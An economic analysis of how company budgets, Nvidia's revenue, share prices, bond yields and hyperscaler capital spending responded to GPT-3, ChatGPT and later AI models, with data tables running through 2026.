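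Microsoft made the largest financial commitment. On 23 January 2023 it announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI, partly to pay for specialised supercomputers (Microsoft (2023)). It did not disclose the amount, as DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) noted. The usual figure of $10 billion came from the news site Semafor, and Microsoft didn't confirm it, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Officially Extends Partnership With OpenAI*.

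ChatGPT didn't start the talks that led to this deal, though it may have increased the sum or sped up the signing. Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021, and the two companies were negotiating again in October 2022, before ChatGPT launched. Google's response is better evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because its managers changed plans they had already made.

Most of these early responses were decisions about people and products. Hyperscaler capex didn't rise in 2023, so ChatGPT's effect on construction came later.

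### Public access and training to follow instructions

Lack of public access may explain why GPT-3 moved budgets less than ChatGPT did, but only until November 2021, when OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3's API. Anyone in a supported country could then sign up and type requests into a web page, although the page was built for developers and using it cost money after a free trial.

GPT-3 was also awkward to use. It continued whatever text it received, so users often had to supply examples to get the answer they wanted. OpenAI fixed much of this with InstructGPT, a version trained on human ratings to follow plain instructions. It became the API's standard model in January 2022.

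So for ten months before ChatGPT, people could sign up for a language model that did roughly what they asked, and no large company declared an emergency. Gwern describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved InstructGPT with a more convenient web interface, and says nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular it would be. Public access and instruction training probably both had to come first, but they weren't enough. OpenAI added a better model, a conversation that remembered earlier messages, and a free web page that people could use without instructions. These changes were modest, and a forecaster who tracked only AI's capabilities would have missed their importance.

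### Visible demand

The API attracted tens of thousands of applications in its first few months. ChatGPT had at least a thousand times as many users within two months. Executives could dismiss the API's customers as enthusiasts, but by early 2023 their own children were probably using ChatGPT for homework.

Google had been waiting for evidence of this kind. Jack Krawczyk, who later helped lead the Bard team, had wanted to put LaMDA, a chatbot that Google built in 2021, into its voice assistant. He told Kahn that Google held back because it didn't know whether people would accept answers that sounded confident but were sometimes wrong. He said there were signs in the autumn of 2022 that they would. He avoided naming ChatGPT, but it was clearly the biggest of those signs.

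This only partly supports the view that budgets follow paying customers, because almost nobody was paying for ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023, after Google had reorganised and Microsoft had signed its deal. If 2% of 100 million users had subscribed, they would have brought in $480 million a year, equal to 0.3% of hyperscaler capex in 2022. Companies were reacting to how many people used ChatGPT and guessing that revenue would follow.

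### The threat to search advertising

Google's search engine brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60% of Alphabet's revenue. If chatbots had taken 5% of that, Google would have lost $8 billion a year, almost 90 times the estimated hardware cost of developing GPT-4. GPT-3 had posed no such threat, because its customers were software developers who had no reason to stop using Google.

Google had lost advertising to competitors before without panicking. Its share of American search advertising was on course to fall from 67% in 2016 to 54% in 2023, while Amazon's had grown from 3% to 23%, according to The Economist's *Is Google’s 20-year dominance of search in peril?*. But Amazon was taking shoppers from a search engine that still worked. A chatbot that answers the question directly removes the reason to click on an advertisement, so Google could lose advertising income even if its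 own chatbot became the most popular. This also helps explain why Google had kept LaMDA from the public.

The losses hadn't appeared by the time Google acted, or for months afterwards. In July 2023 Kahn reported that Google's share of searches had risen slightly, to 93.1%, since Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Bing's share was still 2.8%. Google was therefore responding to losses it feared. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". This fits the rivalry view, with Microsoft as the challenger that had less to lose.

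In December 2025 Google's Gemini models caused the same alarm at OpenAI, where Sam Altman declared a code red, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

The threat to search explains Google's response well. It partly explains Microsoft's, since Microsoft stood to gain whatever Google lost, but it doesn't explain Meta's, because Meta had no search business to protect.

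### Beliefs about scaling inside companies

Gwern argued that the response to GPT-3 was weak because OpenAI's competitors had the chips, money and staff but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He thought the companies' different circumstances contributed to this. DeepMind had a rich parent and believed that its researchers and private code would keep it ahead, so it could work slowly. OpenAI couldn't win by copying DeepMind with less money, so it had more reason to risk everything on larger models, and each success helped it raise money for the next model.

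Brin (2025) has since confirmed much of this. Speaking at Stanford in December 2025, in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, he said that Google "underinvested" after its researchers published the transformer in 2017 and didn't necessarily scale up the compute. He also said Google was "too scared" to bring the technology to the public, because "chatbots say dumb things". He was speaking long after the event, when Google had caught up and could more easily admit mistakes, but he has little reason to invent a failure of his own company.

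The two problems Brin admitted to probably mattered at different times. Disbelief in scaling is a good explanation for 2020. By 2022 that disbelief had weakened considerably, since Google had trained PaLM and had a chatbot that, according to Grant and Metz, could rival ChatGPT. Google's researchers can't have learned much from ChatGPT about what language models could do, but its managers learned that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes and that a competitor would release one whether or not Google did.

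In May 2022 Gwern still expected the largest companies to be too frightened of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction. He compared ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the American government into a space race, and argued that nobody can predict such moments because people don't know in advance what will convince them. If he is right, we can use the wake-up view to describe a surge afterwards but not to predict when the next one will come.

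### The state of the economy

Economic conditions should have favoured GPT-3, since borrowing was cheap and companies could easily have paid for a few more expensive training runs. The pandemic did get in the way, because chips were scarce and, Gwern thought, people were distracted from progress in AI. But DeepMind trained Gopher during the first winter of the pandemic, so neither problem made large projects impossible.

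When ChatGPT appeared, American interest rates were around 4% and technology companies were cutting costs. Meta had announced 11,000 job cuts three weeks earlier, and it lowered its 2023 capital spending forecast in February 2023 and announced another 10,000 job cuts in March. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January, and Microsoft announced 10,000 cuts five days before its OpenAI deal. Companies in this position would normally postpone uncertain projects.

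Their quick response to ChatGPT is therefore more impressive than it would have been in 2021. The cuts may have helped, because managers who are already closing projects can move people more easily, and a company with a falling share price needs something new to promise investors. That might explain the reorganisations, but it doesn't explain well why Microsoft committed billions of dollars to another company while laying off its own staff.

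### Whether GPT-3 mattered more than its budget effect suggests

GPT-3 may have had a large effect that took several years to appear. Gwern wrote that by May 2022, DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling, and several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, including one that Facebook released to researchers. Some of GPT-3's creators left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI spent more than $400 million on compute and data in 2022, according to leaks cited in *Report on Frontier Model Training*. That is three times what its donors gave it from 2016 to 2020. Gwern's essay had asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, and the answer in a 2025 editorial note on the essay is "Roughly, yes".

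This is good evidence that GPT-3 changed the direction of research, and a laboratory can change direction without a much larger budget. Gopher took less than twice GPT-3's compute, so it probably cost several million dollars, and DeepMind trained it in a data centre that Google already owned. A research director can approve a project of that size. Even OpenAI's $400 million was only about 0.25% of what the hyperscalers spent on capex that year. A finance chief and a board must approve spending tens of billions on new data centres, and they have to believe that enough customers will use them.

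The effects of GPT-3 and ChatGPT on budgets can't be separated perfectly. In May 2022, Gwern mentioned big investments by Google and Facebook in AI chips that were due to come into use over the following two years. GPT-3 may have prompted some of this spending, but the companies' accounts don't show how much.

GPT-3 also made the response to ChatGPT faster. Google could announce Bard ten weeks after ChatGPT's release because it had spent the previous two years training large language models. Without that work, Google would have had to start with basic research. Some of ChatGPT's apparent effect on budgets was therefore due to GPT-3, although GPT-3 alone had not led any of the largest companies to build for it on the scale Jones expected.

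## Did financial markets see it coming? Nvidia's 2023 forecast and the repricing of AI shares

If investors understood early what AI was worth, share prices should have risen well before budgets did. Some prices moved soon after ChatGPT's launch, but the most famous jump came almost six months later, when Nvidia's forecast showed how much demand there was for its AI chips.

### Nvidia's forecast of May 2023

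On 24 May 2023 Nvidia published results for the quarter to April that looked mixed at first. Revenue was $7.19 billion, 13% lower than a year earlier, because sales of graphics products for video games had fallen by 38%. Sales to data centres had grown by 14% to a record $4.28 billion.

Nvidia (2023) forecast revenue of $11 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 2%, which was 53% more than it had just earned. Analysts had expected revenue to stay about the same, at $7.2 billion, according to Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) Q1 2024 earnings results beat EPS & revenue expectations*. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for First Quarter Fiscal 2024* (2023) reported that Nvidia's shares rose 25% the day after the forecast.

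Nvidia's forecast still came as news 175 days after ChatGPT's launch because nobody outside the industry could see the orders for AI chips. Cloud companies report capex as a single total after each quarter ends, and they don't say how many AI chips they have ordered. Microsoft hadn't named a sum for its OpenAI deal, and Meta had lowered its capex forecast. Nvidia sold to all of these companies, so its managers could add up the orders months before an outside analyst could.

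Investors could learn from the forecast how much Nvidia's customers were buying, but very little about why. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that companies were racing to put generative AI into every product, and that $1 trillion of existing data centre equipment would switch to chips like Nvidia's. His explanation sounds like the rivalry view, but he also had a commercial reason to give it, since he was trying to sell the chips.

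### Nvidia's data-centre revenue since ChatGPT

Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres have grown 25-fold since that report. The table shows selected quarters. Figures marked "about" are calculated from growth rates that Nvidia published later.

| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | about $3.6 billion | $6.1 billion |
| April 2023 | $4.3 billion | $7.2 billion |
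| January 2024 | about $18 billion | $22.1 billion |
| April 2024 | $22.6 billion | $26.0 billion |
| October 2024 | about $31 billion | about $35 billion |
| April 2025 | about $39 billion | $44.1 billion |
| July 2025 | about $41 billion | $46.7 billion |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $57.0 billion |
| January 2026 | about $62 billion | $68.1 billion |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $81.6 billion |
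| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $115.8 billion |

The wake-up view predicts a visible break from the earlier trend, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue shows the clearest one in the record. It grew by 14% in the year to April 2023 and by 427% in the year after, according to *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for First Quarter Fiscal 2025*. Hyperscaler capex fell slightly in 2023, though. Unless nearly all of Nvidia's growth came from other buyers, the hyperscalers must have been moving money from other equipment to AI chips that year, which companies can do much faster than they can change their total spending.

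The jump in revenue also overstates the jump in physical supply. Nvidia reported that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from 66.8% to 78.9% in the year to April 2024. Total revenue grew by 262%, but the cost of what it sold grew by only about 130%. Higher prices and more profitable products account for the rest. Davidson's growth rates measure the number of chips regardless of price, so they aren't directly comparable with growth in Nvidia's sales.

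Growth almost stopped in mid-2025, when American export controls removed about $8 billion in sales of the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, from Nvidia's forecast for the July quarter. Growth then sped up again, with data-centre revenue up 66% from a year earlier in the October 2025 quarter, 117% in the July 2026 quarter (Nvidia, 2026) and 110% in the October 2026 quarter, the latest reported.

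The mix of buyers has changed too. Customers that Nvidia classes as hyperscale accounted for $60.1 billion of the latest quarter's total, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to everyone else, including smaller cloud companies and industrial firms, nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, which implies that hyperscale sales grew by about 71%. Nvidia had also committed $390 billion to its suppliers, up from $279 billion. That is about 13 times its production costs for the October quarter, so Nvidia too is now placing orders far ahead of its revenue.

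Nvidia's forecasts have become much less surprising since 2023. In May 2026 it forecast revenue of $91 billion for the following quarter, and the actual figure was $96.2 billion. In August it forecast $108 billion, and the actual figure was $115.8 billion. Investors who know that the company usually beats its forecasts by 4–7% can allow for that.

The most recent figures could still change because American regulators are examining Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*.

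### Share prices after ChatGPT and later models

Nvidia's jump followed news about sales. To see whether investors also reacted to AI models themselves, economists use event studies, which measure how prices move around the date of an announcement. They usually compare companies that AI is likely to affect a lot with companies it is unlikely to affect much, so that market-wide price changes cancel out.

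Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) applied this method to ChatGPT. They used AI to judge which work tasks generative AI could affect, then used those scores to measure each company's exposure based on its employees' jobs. They found that shares in the most exposed companies rose by about 5% relative to the least exposed after the launch, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). The effect did not depend on whether a company sold AI products, and it was stronger for companies that owned useful data.

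This is good evidence for the wake-up view, since prices moved after a demonstration that had brought in almost no revenue. But 5% is small for a technology that Davidson thought could add tens of trillions of dollars a year. It also reflects how investors valued companies that might use AI, and a higher share price for a bank or a software firm doesn't give Microsoft a reason to order more servers.

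Borri and colleagues studied later models using a different definition of exposure. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The records covered 380 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) between January 2024 and April 2026. They combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one index of AI use, and measured how closely each American company's shares had followed it over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the market as a whole. They classed the fifth of companies with the closest positive link as highly exposed and the fifth at the other end as least exposed.

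They compared the two groups around the dates of 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 releases by other developers. The table shows how much better the highly exposed group did from the release day to five trading days later. The *t*-statistic, in brackets, is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want a value of about 2 or more before they rule out chance.

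| Adjustment | 29 leading releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% (3.31) | 1.0% (2.60) |
| Market as a whole | 1.2% (2.12) | 0.7% (1.75) |
| Five standard factors and momentum | 0.9% (1.80) | 0.3% (0.72) |

The last row removes the returns that investors would expect from a company's size, valuation, profitability, investment and recent share performance. The effect of the leading releases is highly significant before this adjustment, but afterwards a result this large would occur roughly 8% of the time even if the releases had no effect. None of the study's estimates that adjust for three or more factors reaches the usual 5% threshold, including those that use shorter periods or other sets of factors. The exposed shares had often started rising before the release, perhaps because news leaked or because they were already doing well.

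The effect is probably real, but it is small and hard to connect with budgets. The exposed companies aren't necessarily the ones that build AI. AMD, which designs AI chips, was among the large companies with the most negative exposure, while AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, had the most positive. The study also covers only releases from March 2024 onward, after companies had first decided to spend more.

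The highly exposed group beat the least exposed by 0.60% a week on average, and by 0.34% a week after Borri and colleagues dropped the weeks when a leading model was released. More than half of the gap therefore remained in weeks without a major release. This is more consistent with investors gradually learning which companies AI will help than with investors realizing it suddenly.

### Interest rates as a test of what investors expect

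Share prices can rise because investors expect AI to make a few companies richer. Whether they expect it to transform the whole economy should be easier to tell from long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. People who expect a catastrophe have little reason to save either. In both cases borrowers would have to offer lenders a higher rate. A common textbook formula, with a term added for catastrophe, is

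*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, *θ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and *δ* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that nobody survives. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people came to expect growth of 10% a year, it would rise to 11%. If they expected ordinary growth but a 3% chance of extinction each year, it would be 6%.

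Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in 2023, noting that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Low rates are consistent with both explanations. If markets were wrong, bond investors shared the disbelief that Davidson thought was holding back spending.

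One objection is that economic growth can take different forms, as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argued. AI might bring new products as well as more of the existing ones. If people expect treatments that add decades to their lives, they may save more today to afford them, and interest rates could stay low even though investors expect transformative AI.

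But the expected rise in interest rates is larger under other assumptions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over people's work and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the model, competition for wealth raises interest rates substantially before transformative AI exists.

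Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied bond yields around 30 major releases by four laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term American government bonds, including inflation-protected ones, fell and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress, as judged by a crowdsourced forecast, whereas the simple theory predicts that such news would raise yields.

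The effect is also suspiciously large. According to Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, an earlier version of the study implied that 17 releases in 2023 and 2024 had together made long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. Those yields averaged about 4.25%. In the model that Andrews and Farboodi used, this would mean that investors had cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.6 to 3 percentage points, or had come to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, much less likely. It is hard to believe that these releases made investors so much more pessimistic about growth.

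Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 releases, of which 23 were open-weight models that anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Across all 47, the effect was close to zero. Yields may have risen around open releases because investors expect open models to spread AI's benefits more widely, or to lead more companies to borrow to build their own systems. But if bond investors were reacting to AI progress, yields should have moved differently for strong and weak models, and for releases that brought forward forecasts of general AI and those that didn't. He found no clear difference in either comparison.

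All such estimates are fragile because the windows around releases overlap. Björkegren's windows run from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it. With 47 releases in less than three years, an average trading day falls within about two windows. Inflation reports and central bank decisions also moved yields during this period, and a few that happened to fall near releases could produce a pattern. His regressions allow for the overlap but assume that release dates are unrelated to other news.

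If the fall around closed releases is real, it need not reflect pessimism about AI. PIMCO, a large bond investor, suggests that AI could lower rates by leading people to save more as a precaution and by improving the outlook for government finances. People who think AI may take their jobs have reason to save, and faster growth would raise tax revenue, making government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions whether falling yields show that investors expect less growth. Because yields can fall for several reasons, bond prices are a poor guide to beliefs about AI. They do suggest that budgets could rise enormously without bond investors confidently expecting explosive growth or catastrophe, since either belief should have pushed rates far higher.

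### Whether markets led or followed company budgets

Financial markets reacted after companies had ordered chips but before recorded spending rose. Share prices started to reflect ChatGPT at about the time Google was reassigning staff, so investors and managers responded at roughly the same time. Investors then fell behind because companies had ordered chips that the public didn't know about. But Nvidia's shares jumped in May 2023, before hyperscaler capex had started to rise.

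But enthusiasm for AI shares had begun in the first quarter of 2023, before Nvidia's forecast and before its results showed much benefit from AI. Nvidia's shares rose 239% that year, according to *Anchoring AI Capabilities in Market Valuations* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025), a study based mostly on press reports. Without the 25% jump after the forecast, they would still have risen by about 170%.

The jump in share prices in May is the best evidence in this episode for the view that investment follows paying customers, but Nvidia's customers were mostly other technology companies. Its sales convinced investors that those companies were spending, but investors could not tell from the sales whether the companies were doing so because they had customers of their own, believed in the technology or feared their rivals.

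Share prices have since become a worse guide to spending. In July 2025 Nvidia's shares cost more than $164, about 38 times the company's yearly earnings at that quarter's rate. On 20 November 2026 they fell 14% to close at $125.53, about 12 times earnings (Ma 2026, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*), even though quarterly data-centre revenue had more than doubled since July 2025. Huang's resignation and the accounting inquiry explain some of the fall, and investors may also doubt that customers can keep buying at this pace.

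### Whether high share prices made spending easier

A high share price helps a company spend if it sells new shares, pays its staff in shares or uses them to buy other companies. Nvidia had little need to raise money this way. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October 2026 quarter, mostly by buying back shares. The hyperscalers also had large profits already when the surge began.

AI labs depend much more on investors, and a higher valuation lets them raise the same amount by selling a smaller share of the company. Fang and colleagues put OpenAI's value at $29 billion in early 2023 and about $80 billion a year later. To raise $10 billion from new investors, OpenAI would have had to give up about 26% of the company at the first valuation and 11% at the second. The owners could therefore pay for much more compute without losing control.

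A supplier with a high valuation can also help its customers by investing in them. Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, about 2.5% of Nvidia's $4 trillion market value in July 2025, so shareholders could regard it as a small bet. GamesBeat expected OpenAI to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of Nvidia's chips in turn. There is little direct evidence that any company raised its capex because its share price had risen.

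The sell-off of November 2026 may provide some evidence of how falling share prices affect AI budgets. The Nasdaq index fell by more than 4.5% two days after Anthropic listed its shares, as investors wondered whether the debt behind the data centres would pay off, according to Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"*. If share prices matter for budgets, labs that need outside money should cut back first. Nvidia's forecast can't yet reflect any such cuts, because the company issued it on 17 November, three days before the worst fall. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, but that quarter has an extra week, so weekly sales would grow by only about 4%, compared with 20% in the quarter before.

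## How fast did company spending rise after ChatGPT and GPT-4?

The four hyperscalers' total capital spending began to surge in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 3% in 2023, even though companies were ordering far more AI chips by that spring than investors had realised. It then rose by 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025, and the hyperscalers expect it to rise by about 75% in 2026.

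### Capex by company and by quarter

The table shows capital spending in billions of dollars, as defined in Fitzgerald's yearly review, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. He counts purchases of property and equipment, plus assets that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft acquired through finance leases. The figures cover each whole company, so Amazon's include warehouses and delivery vans. The 2021 figures for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are calculated from the growth rates Fitzgerald reported a year later. The last row gives the companies' forecasts from October 2026.

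| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 73.7 | 24.6 | 19.2 | 25.8 | 143 | – |
| 2022 | 67.5 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 28.4 | 159 | +11% |
| 2023 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 41.2 | 155 | −3% |
| 2024 | 83.9 | 52.5 | 39.2 | 75.6 | 251 | +62% |
| 2025 | 134.7 | 91.5 | 72.2 | 118.0 | 416 | +66% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 | +73–78% |

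A decade ago the four companies spent $31 billion a year, according to Bloomberg figures in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). More than half of their capex since 2000 has come from the start of 2024 onward. Bloomberg's total for 2025 was $359 billion, 14% below Fitzgerald's. Leases probably explain part of the difference, since Microsoft alone acquired $29 billion of equipment through leases in 2025.

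Whether spending rose above its earlier trend depends on which years we measure that trend from. Spending stayed below the 2020 to 2022 trend of 28% yearly growth for two full years after ChatGPT, but by 2026 it should be about $300 billion above it. Most of the growth in that earlier period came in 2021, however, when Amazon was expanding its warehouses for the pandemic. Growth slowed to 11% in 2022, and spending rose above that slower trend in 2024.

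The quarterly totals come from Fitzgerald and, for the last quarter of 2025, from Platformonomics (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the growth rates in those sources.

| Quarter | Four-company capex | A year earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $114 billion | about $65 billion | +76% |
| October–December 2025 | $128 billion | about $78 billion | +65% |
| January–March 2026 | $133 billion | about $77 billion | +72% |
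| April–June 2026 | about $172 billion | about $97 billion | about +78% |
| July–September 2026 | $210 billion | $114 billion | +84% |

In the latest quarter, Amazon's capital spending rose 118% from a year earlier to $78.7 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Alphabet's rose 114% and Meta's 80%. Microsoft was the first to raise its spending in 2023, but this time its spending rose only about 29%, to the $45.2 billion reported in AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. The four companies need to spend another $205–225 billion in the last quarter to meet their full-year forecasts. That would be 60–76% more than a year earlier, so growth may soon slow a little.

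### Epoch AI's estimate of 70% a year

The 70% annual growth that Epoch AI measured since GPT-4 also includes Oracle's spending, and it counts cash purchases plus the full value of new finance leases. This method can give a different total from a company's own capex figure. For January to March 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $31.9 billion, including $4.7 billion of finance leases. But it paid $30.9 billion in cash that quarter, apparently including some for goods that had arrived earlier, so Epoch AI's method gives $35.6 billion, 12% more than Microsoft's figure. Such timing differences partly cancel out over longer periods, and the gap was about 5% over the first nine months of 2026.

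Some of the lease figures are estimates. For example, Meta doesn't report new leases in the standard form, so Epoch AI infers them from changes in Meta's leased assets and may miss some.

Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the five companies would spend $770 billion that year if the trend continued, although company statements and analysts pointed to slower growth. The trend has been more accurate so far. It implied $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the companies spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The four hyperscalers' latest forecasts total about $730 billion, and CIO Dive reported that Oracle had raised its yearly budget to $50 billion by December 2025. Together, these amounts would slightly exceed the trend.

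The 70% rate depends on starting in 2023, when spending was low. With the October forecasts for 2026, the four hyperscalers' capex grows by about 68% a year when measured from 2023, but only 46% when measured from 2022.

### Why total capex was flat in 2023

In 2023, capex cuts at Amazon and Meta outweighed Microsoft's increase. Amazon's capex fell by 20% and Meta's by 12%, while Alphabet's rose by 2% and Microsoft's by 45%. The table shows how capex growth turned during the year at the three cloud companies, using rates from Platformonomics (2023) for the first quarter and Platformonomics (2023) for the third.

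| Quarter | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2022 | $15.3 billion | $9.7 billion | $6.3 billion | $31.2 billion |
| January–March 2023 | $14.3 billion | $6.2 billion | $7.8 billion | $28.3 billion |
| July–September 2022 | $15.8 billion | $7.3 billion | $6.6 billion | $29.6 billion |
| July–September 2023 | $12.8 billion | $8.1 billion | $11.2 billion | $32.0 billion |

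Amazon's warehouses are part of the explanation. Its finance chief expected spending on warehouses and transport to fall that year, according to S&P Global (2023). But Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, also cut its infrastructure spending by 10%, to $24.8 billion, which Fitzgerald says was its first decline. If we count only AWS's part of Amazon's spending, the four companies' capex still rose by only about 6% in 2023.

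Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity grew about sixfold that year, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew about fivefold. The companies evidently responded by changing what they bought in 2023 and how much they spent in 2024. A cloud company can buy AI chips within its existing budget if it keeps ordinary servers for longer. Google, for instance, skipped the large server replacement that Fitzgerald had expected in 2022 and extended the period over which it writes off servers from four years to six. It put off the replacement before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot boom can't have been the reason, but the delay still left more money for AI chips.

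The accounts don't show how much money each company moved to AI. Microsoft's capex had been 13–14% of revenue for years, then rose by about four percentage points. Fitzgerald attributed the excess, about $9 billion or 22% of Microsoft's 2023 capex, to AI. His estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out any AI chips that Microsoft bought in place of ordinary equipment. It also leaves out the billions that Microsoft paid to rent AI chips from CoreWeave and other smaller cloud companies. Rent counts as an operating expense, so this spending isn't in the four-company total either.

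Google chose to keep its capex flat, at least at first. In February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, it told investors to expect no increase that year, even though its managers were already moving staff onto AI products. Amazon also had trouble getting chips. According to Fitzgerald, it resisted hosting Nvidia's own cloud service for months before agreeing, and it received far fewer of Nvidia's best chips than its share of the cloud market would suggest.

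This fits poorly with the rivalry view, because Google had the most to fear from ChatGPT but raised its capex by only 2%. Microsoft, which hosted ChatGPT and could see how much computing its users needed, raised its spending first. Google followed later. More than a third of its 2023 capex came in the last quarter, and its finance chief, Ruth Porat, attributed the increase to opportunities in AI and promised "notably larger" spending in 2024, S&P Global reported. Rivalry may have led companies to reassign staff within weeks but to raise construction budgets only after a year.

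### The lag at each stage

The table gives the first clear sign of each stage of the response. To measure from GPT-4 instead, subtract three and a half months.

| Stage | First clear sign | Time after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI, January 2023 | Under 2 months |
| Commitment | Chip orders behind Nvidia's forecast, May 2023 | Under 6 months |
| Recorded spending at one company | Microsoft's capex up 70% in a year, July–September 2023 | 7–10 months |
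| Recorded spending at all four | Yearly total above its 2022 level, 2024 | 13–25 months |
| Working compute in existing buildings | Sixfold growth in new AI capacity, 2023 | Within about 13 months |
| Working compute at very large sites | Google and xAI data centres, August and September 2024 | 20–21 months |

Some new AI chips were running before total capex rose, because companies could put the first ones into data centres they already had. They needed much larger budgets only once they had to build new data centres. The date when chips in existing data centres started running is approximate, because Epoch AI counts chips sold, and some may not have had power for months. The announcement came early partly because Microsoft and OpenAI were already negotiating before ChatGPT's release.

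According to Epoch AI's record of the biggest AI data centres, Google's site at Papillion had computing power equal to 80,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in August 2024, and xAI's Colossus 1 overtook it three weeks later with 100,000. Since then, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months.

Companies were slower to tell investors about higher capital spending than to announce AI products. In June 2023, more than six months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft's finance and technology chiefs prepared investors for a large increase. Amazon still had no capital spending figure for 2024 when the year began.

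### From decision to operation at one data centre

Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin began operating in April 2026, more than 40 months after ChatGPT's launch and 34 months after Microsoft warned investors about its budget. Before a company can install chips at such a site, it has to find land, get permits, secure a grid connection and put up the building. Fitzgerald wrote that power is the hardest thing to get, and that the capex of 2024 had been in preparation for years.

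The chips come last, and Microsoft tracks the time from their delivery to their first use, which it calls dock-to-live time. It cut that time by nearly half in its largest regions in the year to June 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). Fairwater opened six weeks ahead of schedule. Six extra weeks of rent on the 72-chip rack described earlier would bring in $0.8–1.2 million, around a fifth of what the rack costs to install.

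Building the site takes up most of the time in a data centre project, but most of the money goes on chips. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capex in early 2026 was for short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and Alphabet's share for servers and networking was similar. If a company decides to build a $9 billion data centre over three years and buys $6 billion of equipment in the last six months, it will have recorded at most $3 billion after two and a half years, even if it made the whole decision on the first day. Recorded capex can therefore accelerate long after executives decide to spend the money, and some of the growth in 2025 and 2026 probably reflects decisions from 2023 and 2024.

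In late 2025 the research firm Synergy counted nearly 1,300 hyperscale data centres in operation and another 770 in planning or construction, according to CIO Dive.

### Growth in computing capacity

The AI computing capacity that suppliers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. This is slower than the sixfold growth of 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went on sale in large numbers. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

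Capacity has still grown much faster than capex. If spending rises by 70% and new capacity by 150%, each dollar buys about 47% more compute than a year earlier. Part of this gain comes from better chips, and the rest comes from AI's growing share of the budget. For example, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful.

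Davidson's central estimate was that the number of chips would grow by 25% a year after a wake-up. Broadcom's best quarter suggests that production of the chips AI companies want most can grow far faster than overall chip production. It doesn't refute Davidson's estimate, which covers the whole industry, because Broadcom may have taken factory space from others.

### How forecasters missed the surge

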